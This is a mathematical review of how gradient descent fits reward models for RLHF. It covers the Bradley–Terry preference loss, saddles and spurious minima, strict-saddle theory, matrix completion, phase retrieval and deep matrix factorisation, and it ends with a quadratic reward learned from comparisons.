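# Optimisation landscapes in reward-model training: does gradient descent reach the intended reward?

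## How a reward model is fitted and what could keep it from the intended reward

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that assigns a single numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons in which an annotator, either a person or another AI system, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The trained model can score responses that no annotator has read, and developers use these scores to train a language model to produce higher-scoring responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

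Comparisons suit tasks whose goal is hard to write down. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a rater who cannot say whether a response deserves a reward of 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate, concise or safe of two. However, each label records only which response the rater preferred, not by how much or why.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a basic pipeline with three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Errors in the reward model therefore pass into the policy. Whether the second step produces the intended reward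 depends on the shape of the loss function, the comparisons, and what the labels measure.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the preference loss

Most reward models for text are modified language models. Developers add a small linear layer, the scalar head, which turns the network's final internal representation of the prompt and response into one number. The networks range from 350 million to about 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). Each training example consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻.

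To turn labels into a training objective, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every item has a positive strength p, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as p = eʳ, where r is the score, and dividing through by the first term gives

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(Δ), with Δ = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

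Here Δ is the reward gap and σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Theorems about reward learning usually assume that some fixed function r\*, the generating reward, produced the labels this way.

The preference loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed label:

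ℓ = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)).

Training minimises the average of ℓ over all comparisons, which amounts to logistic regression on differences of reward. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the derivative of ℓ with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(Δ)). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the network's weights is

∇ℓ = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · [∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻)].

A small step against this gradient widens the gap in favour of the chosen response. The factor 1 − σ(Δ) scales the gradient and equals the probability that the model currently gives to the rejected response being preferred. It is about 0.05 at a gap of 3, 0.5 at a gap of zero, and about 0.95 at a gap of −3. The factor is therefore largest for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* attributes the largest gradients to pairs with similar scores. Pairs that the model ranks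 correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If we add to r(x, y) any number c(x) that depends only on the prompt, both scores change equally and c(x) cancels. The zero point of the scores is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, and a response that scores 5 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 2 on another. For the same reason, a theorem can guarantee recovery of the reward that generated the comparisons only up to such shifts.

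### Convex in the scores, usually not in the weights

Gradient descent starts from initial weights θ₀ and repeats the update θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where L is the average loss and η is a small step size. The updates stop changing the weights at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature there. If all its eigenvalues are positive, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some are negative, the point is a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A local minimum is spurious if its loss is higher than the global minimum.

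A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and every local minimum of a convex function is global. The preference loss is convex when the scores themselves are the free variables, because its second derivative in the gap, σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), is always positive and the gap is a linear function of the two scores. The average loss over many comparisons is also convex.

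Shifts remain as flat directions. They are the only ones for a given prompt if the comparison graph, which joins every two responses that annotators compared, is connected. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) removes them by requiring the scores to sum to zero, after which the expected loss is strictly convex and has at most one minimum. (If all labels agree with a single ordering, there is no finite minimum and the scores grow without limit.)

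A neural network does not let the scores vary freely. It computes them from weights, and the map from weights to scores is not linear. The smallest example needs two weights, a and b, that act one after the other on a single feature of the response, so that the score is a·b times the feature. Take one pair of responses whose features differ by 1, and suppose that annotators prefer the first response three times in four. The gap is ab, and the average loss is

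L(a, b) = −¾ log σ(ab) − ¼ log σ(−ab).

The loss is a bowl-shaped function of the gap, with its minimum at log 3 (about 1.10), where the predicted probability is exactly ¾. Plotted against a and b instead, it has two separate valleys along the curves where ab = log 3, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. The points (1.05, 1.05) and (−1.05, −1.05) lie at the bottom of these valleys, where the loss is 0.56. The loss is higher at the origin, halfway between them, at 0.69, so it is not a convex function of a and b.

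The gradient is (σ(ab) − ¾) · (b, a), which is zero at the origin. The Hessian at the origin has zeros on its diagonal and −¼ off it. Its eigenvalues are −¼ along the line a = b and +¼ along the line a = −b, so the origin is a saddle. Gradient descent with a small step size converges to the saddle from any start exactly on the line a = −b and reaches one of the valleys from everywhere else. Escaping the saddle can be slow. From a = b = 0.001, with a step size of 0.1, the weights take nearly 190 steps to reach 0.1, while the loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.691. Someone watching the loss curve would see a plateau and might stop the run.

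The example also shows how such points arise. At the origin, a wider gap would fit the labels better, but a small change in a or b alone does not change the gap, so the gradient in the weights is zero. In general, this gradient combines the slope of the loss in each score with the sensitivity of that score to each weight. Training can stall at a poor fit only where no small change in the weights moves the scores, to first order, in a direction that lowers the loss.

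A spurious local minimum requires one more bend in the curve of the gap. Suppose a single weight w controls the gap of one pair, and the gap, plotted against w, has a peak of height 3 and, further along, a peak of height 1. The loss then has a minimum at each peak, about 0.05 at the first and 0.31 at the second. Gradient descent that starts near the lower peak settles in the minimum with the higher loss.

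Training can succeed even when the loss is non-convex. For some non-convex problems, mathematicians have proved that every local minimum is global and that every saddle has a direction of descent. Matrix factorisation is one such problem, and the product ab is its smallest case. There is no such general guarantee for reward networks.

### Linear rewards as a baseline

The trouble disappears if the reward is linear in its weights. Let φ(x, y) be a fixed list of d numbers, the features of a response, and let the reward be the weighted sum ω·φ(x, y). A developer who freezes a language model and trains only the scalar head is in this position, because the frozen network supplies the features. The gap for comparison i is ω·dᵢ, where dᵢ is the difference between the features of the two responses, and the Hessian of the average loss over n comparisons is

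(1/n) Σ σ(ω·dᵢ)(1 − σ(ω·dᵢ)) dᵢdᵢᵀ.

This matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The loss is convex in ω, and every critical point is a global minimum.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, prove how fast gradient descent gets there. They assume features of length at most 1 and weights of length at most F, and they use projected gradient descent: whenever an update carries ω out of the ball of radius F, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest point of the ball. With step size e^(−2F), their theorem gives

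‖ωₜ − ω̂‖²\_Σ ≤ O((1 − 1/n)ᵗ)

after t steps, where ω̂ is the best fit to the data and Σ is the average of the matrices dᵢdᵢᵀ. The left-hand side is the mean squared difference between the current reward gaps and those of the best fit, over the training comparisons. It is blind to any disagreement about responses that those comparisons do not bear on.

The short form of the rate omits large constants. In the appendix, Nika and colleagues derive a factor of 1 − C/L per step for the loss. L = 2e^(2F) bounds the curvature, and C is ξe^(−2F)(1 + e^(−2F)) divided by n(1 + e^(2F))², where ξ is the smallest squared length of any dᵢ. For large F, C/L is close to ξe^(−8F)/(2n), so each unit added to F multiplies the number of steps needed under the guarantee by about 3,000. With F = 1, ξ = 1 and 10,000 comparisons, the guaranteed progress per step is about 1.5 parts in 100 million, which is far too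 little to explain why training works in practice.

One step of the proof also fails in general. The constant C rests on a positive lower bound for the size of the gradient everywhere in the ball, yet the gradient is zero at any minimum in the ball's interior. Fast convergence does not depend on that step, and a standard argument gives a better rate. Inside the ball every gap lies between −2F and 2F, so the factor σ(1 − σ) in the Hessian is at least 1/(2 + e^(2F) + e^(−2F)). If training starts at ω = 0, all later iterates stay in the space that the vectors dᵢ span, and there the loss curves upwards in every direction. With step size 1, the squared distance to the best fit then shrinks at each step by a factor of at least

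1 − λ/(2 + e^(2F) + e^(−2F)),

where λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of Σ. The dependence on F is still exponential, because the logistic loss flattens as gaps grow, but the exponent is 2F in place of 8F. The number of comparisons has dropped out. In its place stands λ, which is small when the compared responses hardly differ along some direction of feature space. How fast even this simplest reward model trains thus depends on the choice of pairs as well as on the loss.

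### Optimisation, estimation and specification

A reward model that fits its data as well as possible may still not be a good reward. Joar Skalse asks in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* which specification-learning algorithms are guaranteed to converge to a good specification, and whether running RLHF forever would eventually yield a good reward function. An answer has to relate four functions: the reward that training actually returns, the best fit to the data, the generating reward r\*, and the intended reward, which scores responses as the people specifying the task want. Training can go wrong if any of these functions differs from the next.

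In an optimisation failure, the trained reward differs from the best fit because gradient descent stops in a spurious minimum, near a saddle or on a plateau. In an estimation failure, the best fit differs from the generating reward r\* because the data are finite or the model cannot represent r\*. In a specification failure, the generating reward differs from the intended one. The total error is at most the sum of these three distances, under any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The choice of measure matters because, as Skalse points out, two reward functions can be numerically far apart and still rank all policies alike, or be very close and rank them in opposite order.

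Optimisation failures are hard to detect during training. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, includes the related question of whether learning theory can detect that a model is at a local minimum. It concerns scalable oversight, the problem of rewarding AI behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge. Some proofs about oversight methods describe the outcome at an equilibrium of a game between AI systems, and those guarantees hold only if training has converged far enough. A reward model's gradient can be near zero at a minimum, a saddle or a plateau. The Hessian's eigenvalues can distinguish a saddle from a minimum, but not a spurious minimum from a global one, because the loss curves upwards at both. The value of the loss helps little when the lowest achievable value is unknown. In the two-weight example above, the global minimum is 0.56 rather than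 zero because annotators choose the second response a quarter of the time.

Estimation failures remain even if the optimiser is perfect. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds them for rewards between 0 and 1 and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The error on each training comparison is the difference between the best fit's reward gap and the gap under r\*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared errors sum to at most a constant times log(N/δ), where N measures the size of the class of candidate rewards. The paper gives the constant as 2e, but the proof should square its bound on the slope of σ, which makes the constant 4e², or about 30. With the corrected constant, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound on the root-mean-square error in the gaps is 0.22 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.02 for a million.

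More data cannot remove the error that arises when the reward model is unable to express r\*. Nika and colleagues bound how much reward, measured by r\*, a policy loses when it is trained on a fitted linear reward. The main term of the bound shrinks like √(d/n). If r\* is not linear, and the nearest linear reward differs from it by up to ε on some response, the bound gains a term of 2ε that does not shrink with more data. A larger network would reduce ε, but its loss would be non-convex and optimisation would be more likely to fail.

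The errors can also offset one another. Lambert reports that developers most commonly train a reward model for a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. They deliberately stop before reaching the best fit, because the best fit to a finite sample may be further from r\* than an earlier point in training. Convergence theorems that let the number of steps grow on a fixed dataset do not describe this procedure.

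The optimiser cannot fix specification failures, because the intended reward is not in the loss. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) examines reward models trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public dataset of comparisons. These models rely on surface cues that do predict which response annotators chose in that dataset. A better optimiser would not remove this reliance, because using the cues lowers the loss.

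Skalse treats sensitivity to wrong assumptions as a crucial question, separate from convergence. RLHF assumes that labels reflect an underlying reward apart from random noise. Annotators who disagree about values or judge in haste may violate this assumption, and no single scoring function may fit their choices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that the loss is still strictly convex in this case and the fit still converges. When each judgement carries little information, the fit converges to a weighted least-squares compromise between the observed preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared. In one worked example, the resulting reward ranks response B above response A, although people would judge A best on reflection.

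## Strict saddles and the absence of bad minima in matrix factorisation and phase retrieval

The best-understood non-convex problems without spurious minima are matrix factorisation, where the unknown is a product of two matrices, and phase retrieval, where the data are squares of linear measurements. Both resemble simple reward models. For example, a reward that multiplies learned features of the prompt by learned features of the response is a matrix factorisation.

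The proofs combine two facts. The loss has a benign landscape, meaning that it has no bad local minima and curves downwards in some direction at every critical point other than a minimum. Gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a critical point with such downward curvature.

### The strict-saddle property

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, call a critical point x of a function f a strict saddle if the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is negative:

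∇f(x) = 0 and λ\_min(∇²f(x)) < 0.

The definition of a strict saddle also covers local maxima with negative curvature. A function has the strict-saddle property if every critical point is either a local minimum or a strict saddle. The function x² − y⁴ lacks this property because its critical point at the origin is neither. The function decreases along the y-axis from the origin, but its Hessian there has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so it has no direction of negative curvature.

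This plain definition leaves open how negative the curvature is, and it concerns only the critical points themselves. Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, use a quantitative version. A function is (θ, γ, ζ)-strict saddle if at least one of these conditions holds at every point x:

- the gradient is large, ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ θ;
- the curvature is clearly negative in some direction, λ\_min(∇²f(x)) ≤ −γ;
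- x lies within distance ζ of a local minimum.

If an algorithm reaches a point with a small gradient and no strongly negative curvature, that point must then be close to a local minimum. Bounds on running time require this version of the strict-saddle property.

### Why gradient descent avoids strict saddles

Lee and colleagues assume that f is twice continuously differentiable and that its gradient is L-Lipschitz, meaning that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. They prove that gradient descent converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero if the step size η is below 1/L and the starting point is drawn from a distribution with a density.

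The proof treats one step of gradient descent as a map, g(x) = x − η∇f(x), which leaves critical points fixed. Near a saddle, g multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ by about 1 − ηλ, so displacements along directions of negative curvature grow. The stable manifold theorem then implies that the nearby points whose iterates stay near the saddle forever lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and so have zero volume.

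A distant starting point can converge to the saddle only if it reaches this surface after finitely many steps. Because η is below 1/L, g has a smooth inverse, which maps sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. So for any given number of steps, the starting points that reach the surface after that many steps form a set of zero volume. The union of these countably many sets also has zero volume, so a random starting point lies outside it with probability one.

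The same argument covers countably many saddles. In matrix factorisation, however, saddles often form continuous families, because rotating the factors leaves the loss unchanged. *First-order methods almost always avoid saddle points* (2019) handles a continuum of saddles, for step sizes that shrink towards zero, by covering it with countably many small neighbourhoods. An earlier paper with the same main title (2017) extends the result to other algorithms, including block coordinate descent, which updates one group of weights at a time.

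The theorem does not guarantee that the iterates converge. If they have no limit, the probability of converging to a saddle is trivially zero. Lee and colleagues therefore add that a limit exists if the iterates stay bounded and f is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Under the preference loss, the iterates do not stay bounded when all labels agree with a single ordering, so avoiding saddles does not by itself imply that training converges.

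### Escape can take exponential time

The theorem also gives no bound on the number of steps. Suppose the curvature at a saddle is −γ in one direction and the iterate starts at a distance δ from the saddle along that direction. With step size η, the distance grows by a factor of 1 + ηγ per step, so reaching distance 1 takes about log(1/δ)/log(1 + ηγ) steps. A single saddle causes an exponentially long delay only if δ is exponentially small, and a random start rarely lands that close.

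Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, construct a smooth function on which gradient descent itself produces such tiny distances. The function has d variables and 2ᵈ equally good minima. From a uniformly random start in the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, gradient descent passes close to d saddles in turn, leaving each along a different coordinate. While it is near one saddle, the coordinates along which it will escape later ones shrink towards zero, so it comes closer to each successive saddle.

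The same paper gives a simpler example, x₁² − x₂² with step size ¼, in which each step halves the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 3/2. In a chain of saddles with these rates, each delay is at least log 2/log 1.5, or about 1.7, times as long as the one before, so the twentieth is more than 20,000 times as long as the first. Zuo (2020), in *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*, shows that two variables are enough for an exponential delay.

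Adding random noise to gradient descent removes the problem. Du and colleagues compare plain gradient descent with a version that makes a small random move whenever the gradient is small and enough steps have passed since the last such move. This version takes about the same time to escape each saddle. For functions with bounded values and smooth second derivatives, it reaches a point with a small gradient and almost no negative curvature, and the number of steps it needs grows with the dimension d only as the fourth power of log d.

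Training on random batches of comparisons also adds noise, but such guarantees do not necessarily apply. They need noise with enough variance in every direction, and Lee and colleagues point out that noise from sampling training examples often lacks it.

### Rank-one factorisation by hand

The simplest factorisation problem is to recover a vector w\* in d dimensions from the matrix w\*w\*ᵀ. The loss is the sum of squared errors over all entries:

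f(w) = ‖wwᵀ − w\*w\*ᵀ‖² = ‖w‖⁴ − 2(w·w\*)² + ‖w\*‖⁴.

Differentiating once and twice gives

∇f(w) = 4‖w‖²w − 4(w·w\*)w\*,

∇²f(w) = 4‖w‖²I + 8wwᵀ − 4w\*w\*ᵀ.

At a critical point, ‖w‖²w = (w·w\*)w\*, so w is a multiple of w\*. Substituting w = cw\* gives c³ = c, so the only critical points are 0, w\* and −w\*.

At w = ±w\* the Hessian is 4‖w\*‖²I + 4w\*w\*ᵀ. Its eigenvalues are 8‖w\*‖² along w\* and 4‖w\*‖² in every perpendicular direction, so both points are minima, with zero loss. At the origin the Hessian is −4w\*w\*ᵀ, with eigenvalue −4‖w\*‖² along w\* and zero in the other directions. The origin is therefore a strict saddle (or a local maximum when d = 1), and there are no spurious minima.

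With small steps, gradient descent converges to the origin only from starts exactly perpendicular to w\*, which form a set of zero volume. It also escapes quickly from a typical random start. For example, if ‖w\*‖ = 1 and w starts at length 0.1 in a million dimensions, its component along w\* is typically about 0.0001 at first. With a step size of 0.05, that component grows by nearly 20 per cent per step and passes ½ after about 50 steps. This loss has only one saddle to pass, unlike the construction of Du and colleagues.

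### Matrix completion

Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones. The standard application is recommender systems, where rows are users, columns are products and entries are ratings. The task is feasible when the matrix M has low rank r, because a d × d matrix of rank r has only about 2dr free parameters.

The theorems assume that each entry is observed independently with the same probability p. They also assume that M is incoherent, which rules out cases such as a matrix with a single non-zero entry, where the observed entries are all zero if that one is missed. A d × d matrix of rank r with singular value decomposition XDYᵀ is μ-incoherent if no row of X or Y is longer than √(μr/d). The mean squared length of these rows is r/d, so no row's squared length can exceed μ times the mean. The smallest valid μ can be as low as 1 for a matrix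 whose content is evenly spread, and it is d for a matrix with one non-zero entry.

*Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* (Ge, Lee and Ma, 2018; first appeared in 2016) studies symmetric matrices of the form M = ZZᵀ. It begins with the rank-one case and replaces the calculation above with an argument that still works when entries are missing. Let ‖w\*‖ = 1 and let w be a local minimum.

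1. The gradient is zero, so its inner product with w is zero, which gives (w·w\*)² = ‖w‖⁴.
2. The curvature along w\* cannot be negative, which gives ‖w‖² + 2(w·w\*)² ≥ 1. Since (w·w\*)² is at most ‖w‖², it follows that ‖w‖² ≥ 1/3.
3. The inner product of the gradient with w\* is also zero, which gives (w·w\*)(1 − ‖w‖²) = 0. By the first two steps w·w\* is not zero, so ‖w‖ = 1, and the first step then forces w = ±w\*.

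Each step of the argument starts from a sum over the entries of a matrix. If only a random fraction p of the entries is observed, and no entry dominates, the observed sum is close to p times the full sum, so each step still holds with a small error. The direct calculation does not extend to partial observations in the same way, because it solves the critical-point equation exactly.

The argument works only where no coordinate of w is too large. Ge, Lee and Ma therefore add a penalty of λ(‖Uᵢ‖ − α)⁴ for each row Uᵢ of the factor U that is longer than a threshold α. With this penalty, every local minimum recovers M exactly, provided that p is at least poly(μ, r, κ, log d)/d, where κ is the condition number of the factor. Even with noise as large as the entries themselves, every local minimum is close to M if p is large enough.

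Ge, Jin and Zheng give a single argument for several problems of this kind. Write the current estimate as M = UUᵀ and the target as M\* = U\*U\*ᵀ. Rotating U\* does not change M\*, so they first choose the rotation R that brings U\*R closest to U and then examine the direction Δ = U − U\*R. For the loss ½‖M − M\*‖², the curvature along Δ at any critical point is

‖ΔΔᵀ‖² − 3‖M − M\*‖² ≤ −‖M − M\*‖²,

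because ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² is at most 2‖M − M\*‖². Every critical point with the wrong product matrix is therefore a strict saddle, and the line towards the nearest solution is a direction of descent.

The argument extends to incomplete data if the measurements preserve the squared size of every low-rank matrix up to a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, a condition called the restricted isometry property. The bound on the curvature becomes −(1 − 5δ)‖M − M\*‖², which is negative when δ is below 1/5. Random Gaussian combinations of the entries have the property once their number exceeds a constant times dr. Measurements of single entries lack it because they are all zero for a matrix whose only non-zero entry is unobserved.

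For matrix completion, the regulariser fills this gap by keeping all critical points in a region where no row dominates and the observed entries represent the whole matrix well enough. The proof requires p to be at least a constant times μ³r⁴κ⁴ log d/d, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of M\*. For rank 10 and μ = κ = 1, this means on the order of 1,000 log d observed entries per free parameter, far more than counting parameters would suggest.

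According to *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data* (2025), the first proof that gradient descent can complete a matrix without a regulariser dates from 2020. The iterates stay incoherent on their own, which researchers call implicit regularisation. *Global Convergence Analysis of Vanilla Gradient Descent for Asymmetric Matrix Completion* (2025) proves the corresponding result for asymmetric matrices and shows that the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof requires a spectral initialisation, a starting point computed from the leading singular vectors of the observed matrix.

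Cai, Lu and You (2026), in *Near-Optimal Nonconvex Matrix Completion*, reduce the required number of observations to the order of μdr log d · log(dκ). This bound is linear in the rank r, as is the number of free parameters, whereas the bound in the earlier analysis of factorised gradient descent without a regulariser grows as r³. Their algorithm moves along the surface of rank-r matrices and builds its starting point in stages. Each stage corrects the current estimate using the errors on observed entries, then discards the singular components below a threshold that falls by a factor of four each time. The smaller data requirement depends on this starting point, whereas the landscape theorems allow any starting point but require more data. Developers of reward models start from pretrained weights, to which the guarantees for spectral starting points do not apply.

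In *Convexity in Disguise*, Cui and Xu (2026) study gradient descent on general losses of a low-rank matrix, not just squared error. Rotating the factor leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss is not strongly convex even at the solution. In the symmetric case, they add a penalty on the difference between Z\*ᵀZ and ZᵀZ\*, where Z is the current factor and Z\* the true one. The gradient of this penalty is zero whenever Z is optimally rotated towards Z\*, so adding it does not change the path of gradient descent, yet the penalised loss is strongly convex near the solution. Plain gradient descent therefore converges at a steady rate when it starts close to Z\*. The theorem does not exclude spurious minima further away.

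### Phase retrieval

Optical detectors record the intensity of light but not its phase. Phase retrieval is the problem of recovering w\* from the values (x₁·w\*)², …, (xₙ·w\*)², where the vectors xᵢ are known. The sign of w\* cannot be determined from these values, and neither can a common phase factor if the numbers are complex. Since (x·w)² is the inner product of xxᵀ and wwᵀ, each value is a linear measurement of the rank-one matrix w\*w\*ᵀ.

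With real Gaussian vectors xᵢ and unlimited data, the mean squared error of the fit is

2‖wwᵀ − w\*w\*ᵀ‖² + (‖w‖² − ‖w\*‖²)².

The first term is twice the factorisation loss. The second penalises any difference in length between w and w\*, which makes the origin a local maximum and creates a sphere of saddles at the points perpendicular to w\* with length ‖w\*‖/√3. At these saddles the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −8‖w\*‖² along w\*. The only minima are ±w\*.

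Sun, Qu and Wright (2016), in *A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval*, prove that the complex version of this landscape, in which the saddles have length ‖w\*‖/√2, keeps its structure with finitely many measurements. If their number n is at least a constant times d log³ d, then with high probability every point has a large gradient, has a direction of clearly negative curvature, or lies near a solution, where the loss is strongly convex except along the direction that changes only the phase.

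The loss contains fourth powers of Gaussian variables, which are occasionally huge. If the gradient had to be close to its average everywhere, these values would raise the number of samples required to order d². Sun and colleagues avoid this by bounding the gradient only from below, since rare huge values make it larger and cannot create a spurious minimum. A loss with kinks can have spurious minima on finite data even if it has none with unlimited data, according to *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026).

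Sun and colleagues ran gradient descent from 100 random starts with d = 100 and about 2,300 measurements (5d log d), and every run recovered the target. A proof for plain gradient descent came later. The theorem of Lee and colleagues does not apply directly, because the gradient of a quartic loss grows like the cube of the weights, so no single Lipschitz constant L exists.

*Global convergence of gradient descent for phase retrieval* (Fougereux, Josz and Li, 2024) summarises two earlier results. In 2019, Chen and co-authors proved that plain gradient descent from a random Gaussian start converges quickly with d log¹³ d measurements. At d = 100, log¹³ d is about 400 million, while the experiment above succeeded with 23 measurements per dimension. In 2023, Cai and co-authors lowered the number of measurements required for a benign landscape to d log d.

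Fougereux and colleagues then proved that the iterates stay bounded and that gradient descent with small enough steps reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. They assume that the fourth moments of the measurement vectors are close to those of Gaussian vectors. They withdrew an earlier claim about how many measurements are needed because it relied on a false inequality.

The remaining gap is between d log d and d, the smallest order of n for which recovery is possible. McRae (2025), in *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization*, closes it by over-parameterisation. Instead of a vector w, the algorithm fits a d × k matrix X, so that XXᵀ may have rank k although the target has rank one. In a simplified form of one of McRae's theorems, there are no spurious minima if

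(k + 2)α > 2L,

where α is a lower bound on how strongly the measurements respond to any error XXᵀ − w\*w\*ᵀ, and L is an upper bound on their response to the target. For k = 1 the ratio L/α must be below 1.5, and for k = 4 it may be anything below 3.

Extra rank can also make the landscape worse, because the lower bound α must then hold for a larger set of matrices. For general low-rank problems, McRae cites a counterexample by Richard Zhang in which excessive rank creates spurious minima far from the true matrix. This does not happen in phase retrieval because the measurement matrices xxᵀ have no negative eigenvalues, so the contributions of a high-rank error of the form XXᵀ cannot cancel. McRae proves that k of order log d is enough for recovery from order d measurements. In simulations with d = 50 and few measurements, k = 3 recovered the target in all 100 trials, while smaller values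 failed on some of the same problems. *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* (2026) extends the approach to coded diffraction patterns, a more realistic kind of optical measurement.

### Three or more layers and weight decay

The problems so far multiply two factors. Deep matrix factorisation multiplies L of them, like a neural network of L layers without non-linear units. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, classify all critical points of

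‖W\_L ⋯ W₁ − Y‖² + λ₁‖W₁‖² + … + λ\_L‖W\_L‖².

With weight decay, which penalises the squared weights, every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle when there are two layers, but spurious local minima can appear when there are three or more.

Replacing the matrices with single numbers shows why. With two weights, the loss (ab − y)² + λ(a² + b²) has a Hessian at the origin with eigenvalues 2λ + 2y and 2λ − 2y, so the origin is a strict saddle if y is positive and λ is smaller than y. With three weights, the loss is (abc − y)² + λ(a² + b² + c²). The product abc is third order near the origin, so it contributes nothing to the Hessian there. Without weight decay, the Hessian is zero and the origin is a non-strict saddle. With any positive weight decay, all the Hessian's eigenvalues equal 2λ and the origin is a local minimum.

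For y = 1 and λ = 0.1, the loss is 1 at the origin and reaches its global minimum of about 0.29 at a = b = c ≈ 0.96. A strict saddle lies between them at a = b = c ≈ 0.10. Gradient descent that starts with three equal weights below this value shrinks them to zero and never fits the target. The origin is a spurious minimum for λ below about 0.40. For λ between about 0.40 and 0.47, the origin is the global minimum and the non-zero solution is spurious. Above about 0.47, the non-zero solution does not exist.

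For matrices, Chen, Jiang and Wang show that the same choice arises for each singular value of Y. At a local minimum, the network fits some number of the largest singular values and sets the rest to zero, even where fitting more would reduce the loss. Non-strict saddles occur only at the exceptional strengths of weight decay where the non-zero minimum and the saddle merge. For three layers, this happens when λ₁λ₂λ₃ = 27y⁴/256 for one of the singular values y. At all other strengths, gradient descent still avoids saddles, but the local minimum it reaches may not be global, so the two-layer guarantee does not extend to deeper linear networks with weight decay.

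### What the proofs depend on

All the guarantees of a benign landscape above concern losses that are convex in the product matrix, so only the factorisation makes the problem non-convex. Most also use squared error, whose curvature in the product matrix is constant. Ge, Jin and Zheng's argument does not apply if the curvature varies by a factor of 1.5 or more across the relevant low-rank matrices. The curvature of the preference loss falls towards zero as reward gaps grow.

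The solutions must also differ only by a symmetry, such as a change of sign, a rotation of the factors or a common phase. They then all give the same product matrix, and the proof can use the direction from any critical point towards the nearest solution. In a network with non-linear units, sets of weights not related by a symmetry may fit the training data equally well and still score new responses differently.

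Random measurements of part of a matrix are representative of the whole. The results for matrix completion assume that every entry is equally likely to be observed, and Sun and colleagues assume that the target is fixed before the measurements are drawn at random. Preference data contain comparisons between responses instead of direct measurements of their rewards, and developers do not choose the pairs uniformly.

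Finally, the model must be well specified, meaning that the target has the assumed rank and some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly. Ge, Jin and Zheng relax this requirement when every entry is observed. They prove that all local minima then give the best rank-r approximation, provided that the target's r-th singular value is at least 15 times the next one. A generating reward r\* whose components weaken gradually would not meet that condition.

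## Learning factorised rewards from comparisons

The guarantees for matrix factorisation and phase retrieval assume direct measurements, so they do not automatically apply to comparisons, which depend only on differences in reward. But for the simplest factorised reward, switching to comparisons removes some of the saddle points.

### A quadratic reward under squared loss

Let each response be a vector x of d numbers with reward r(x) = (w·x)², and let the generating reward have the same form with weights w\*. Recovering w\* from direct scores would be phase retrieval. Now suppose that the data consist of pairs x and x′, both independent standard Gaussian vectors. With A = xxᵀ − x′x′ᵀ, the reward gap under w is

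Δ = (w·x)² − (w·x′)² = wᵀAw.

Suppose for the moment that annotators report the exact gap Δ\* under w\*, and that training minimises the expected value of (Δ − Δ\*)². Let M = wwᵀ − w\*w\*ᵀ. Then the error on a pair is xᵀMx − x′ᵀMx′, and its expected square follows in three steps.

1. If we rotate the axes so that M is diagonal with entries mᵢ, then xᵀMx = Σ mᵢxᵢ². Each xᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, so xᵀMx has mean tr M and variance 2‖M‖².
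2. The second response contributes an independent copy. In the difference the two means cancel and the variances add, which gives mean 0 and variance 4‖M‖².
3. The expected square of a variable with mean 0 is its variance.

The expected loss is therefore

L(w) = 4‖wwᵀ − w\*w\*ᵀ‖².

This is four times the loss for factorising a fully observed rank-one matrix, so the landscape is benign and has the same critical points. These are global minima at ±w\* and a strict saddle at the origin, where the Hessian is now −16w\*w\*ᵀ.

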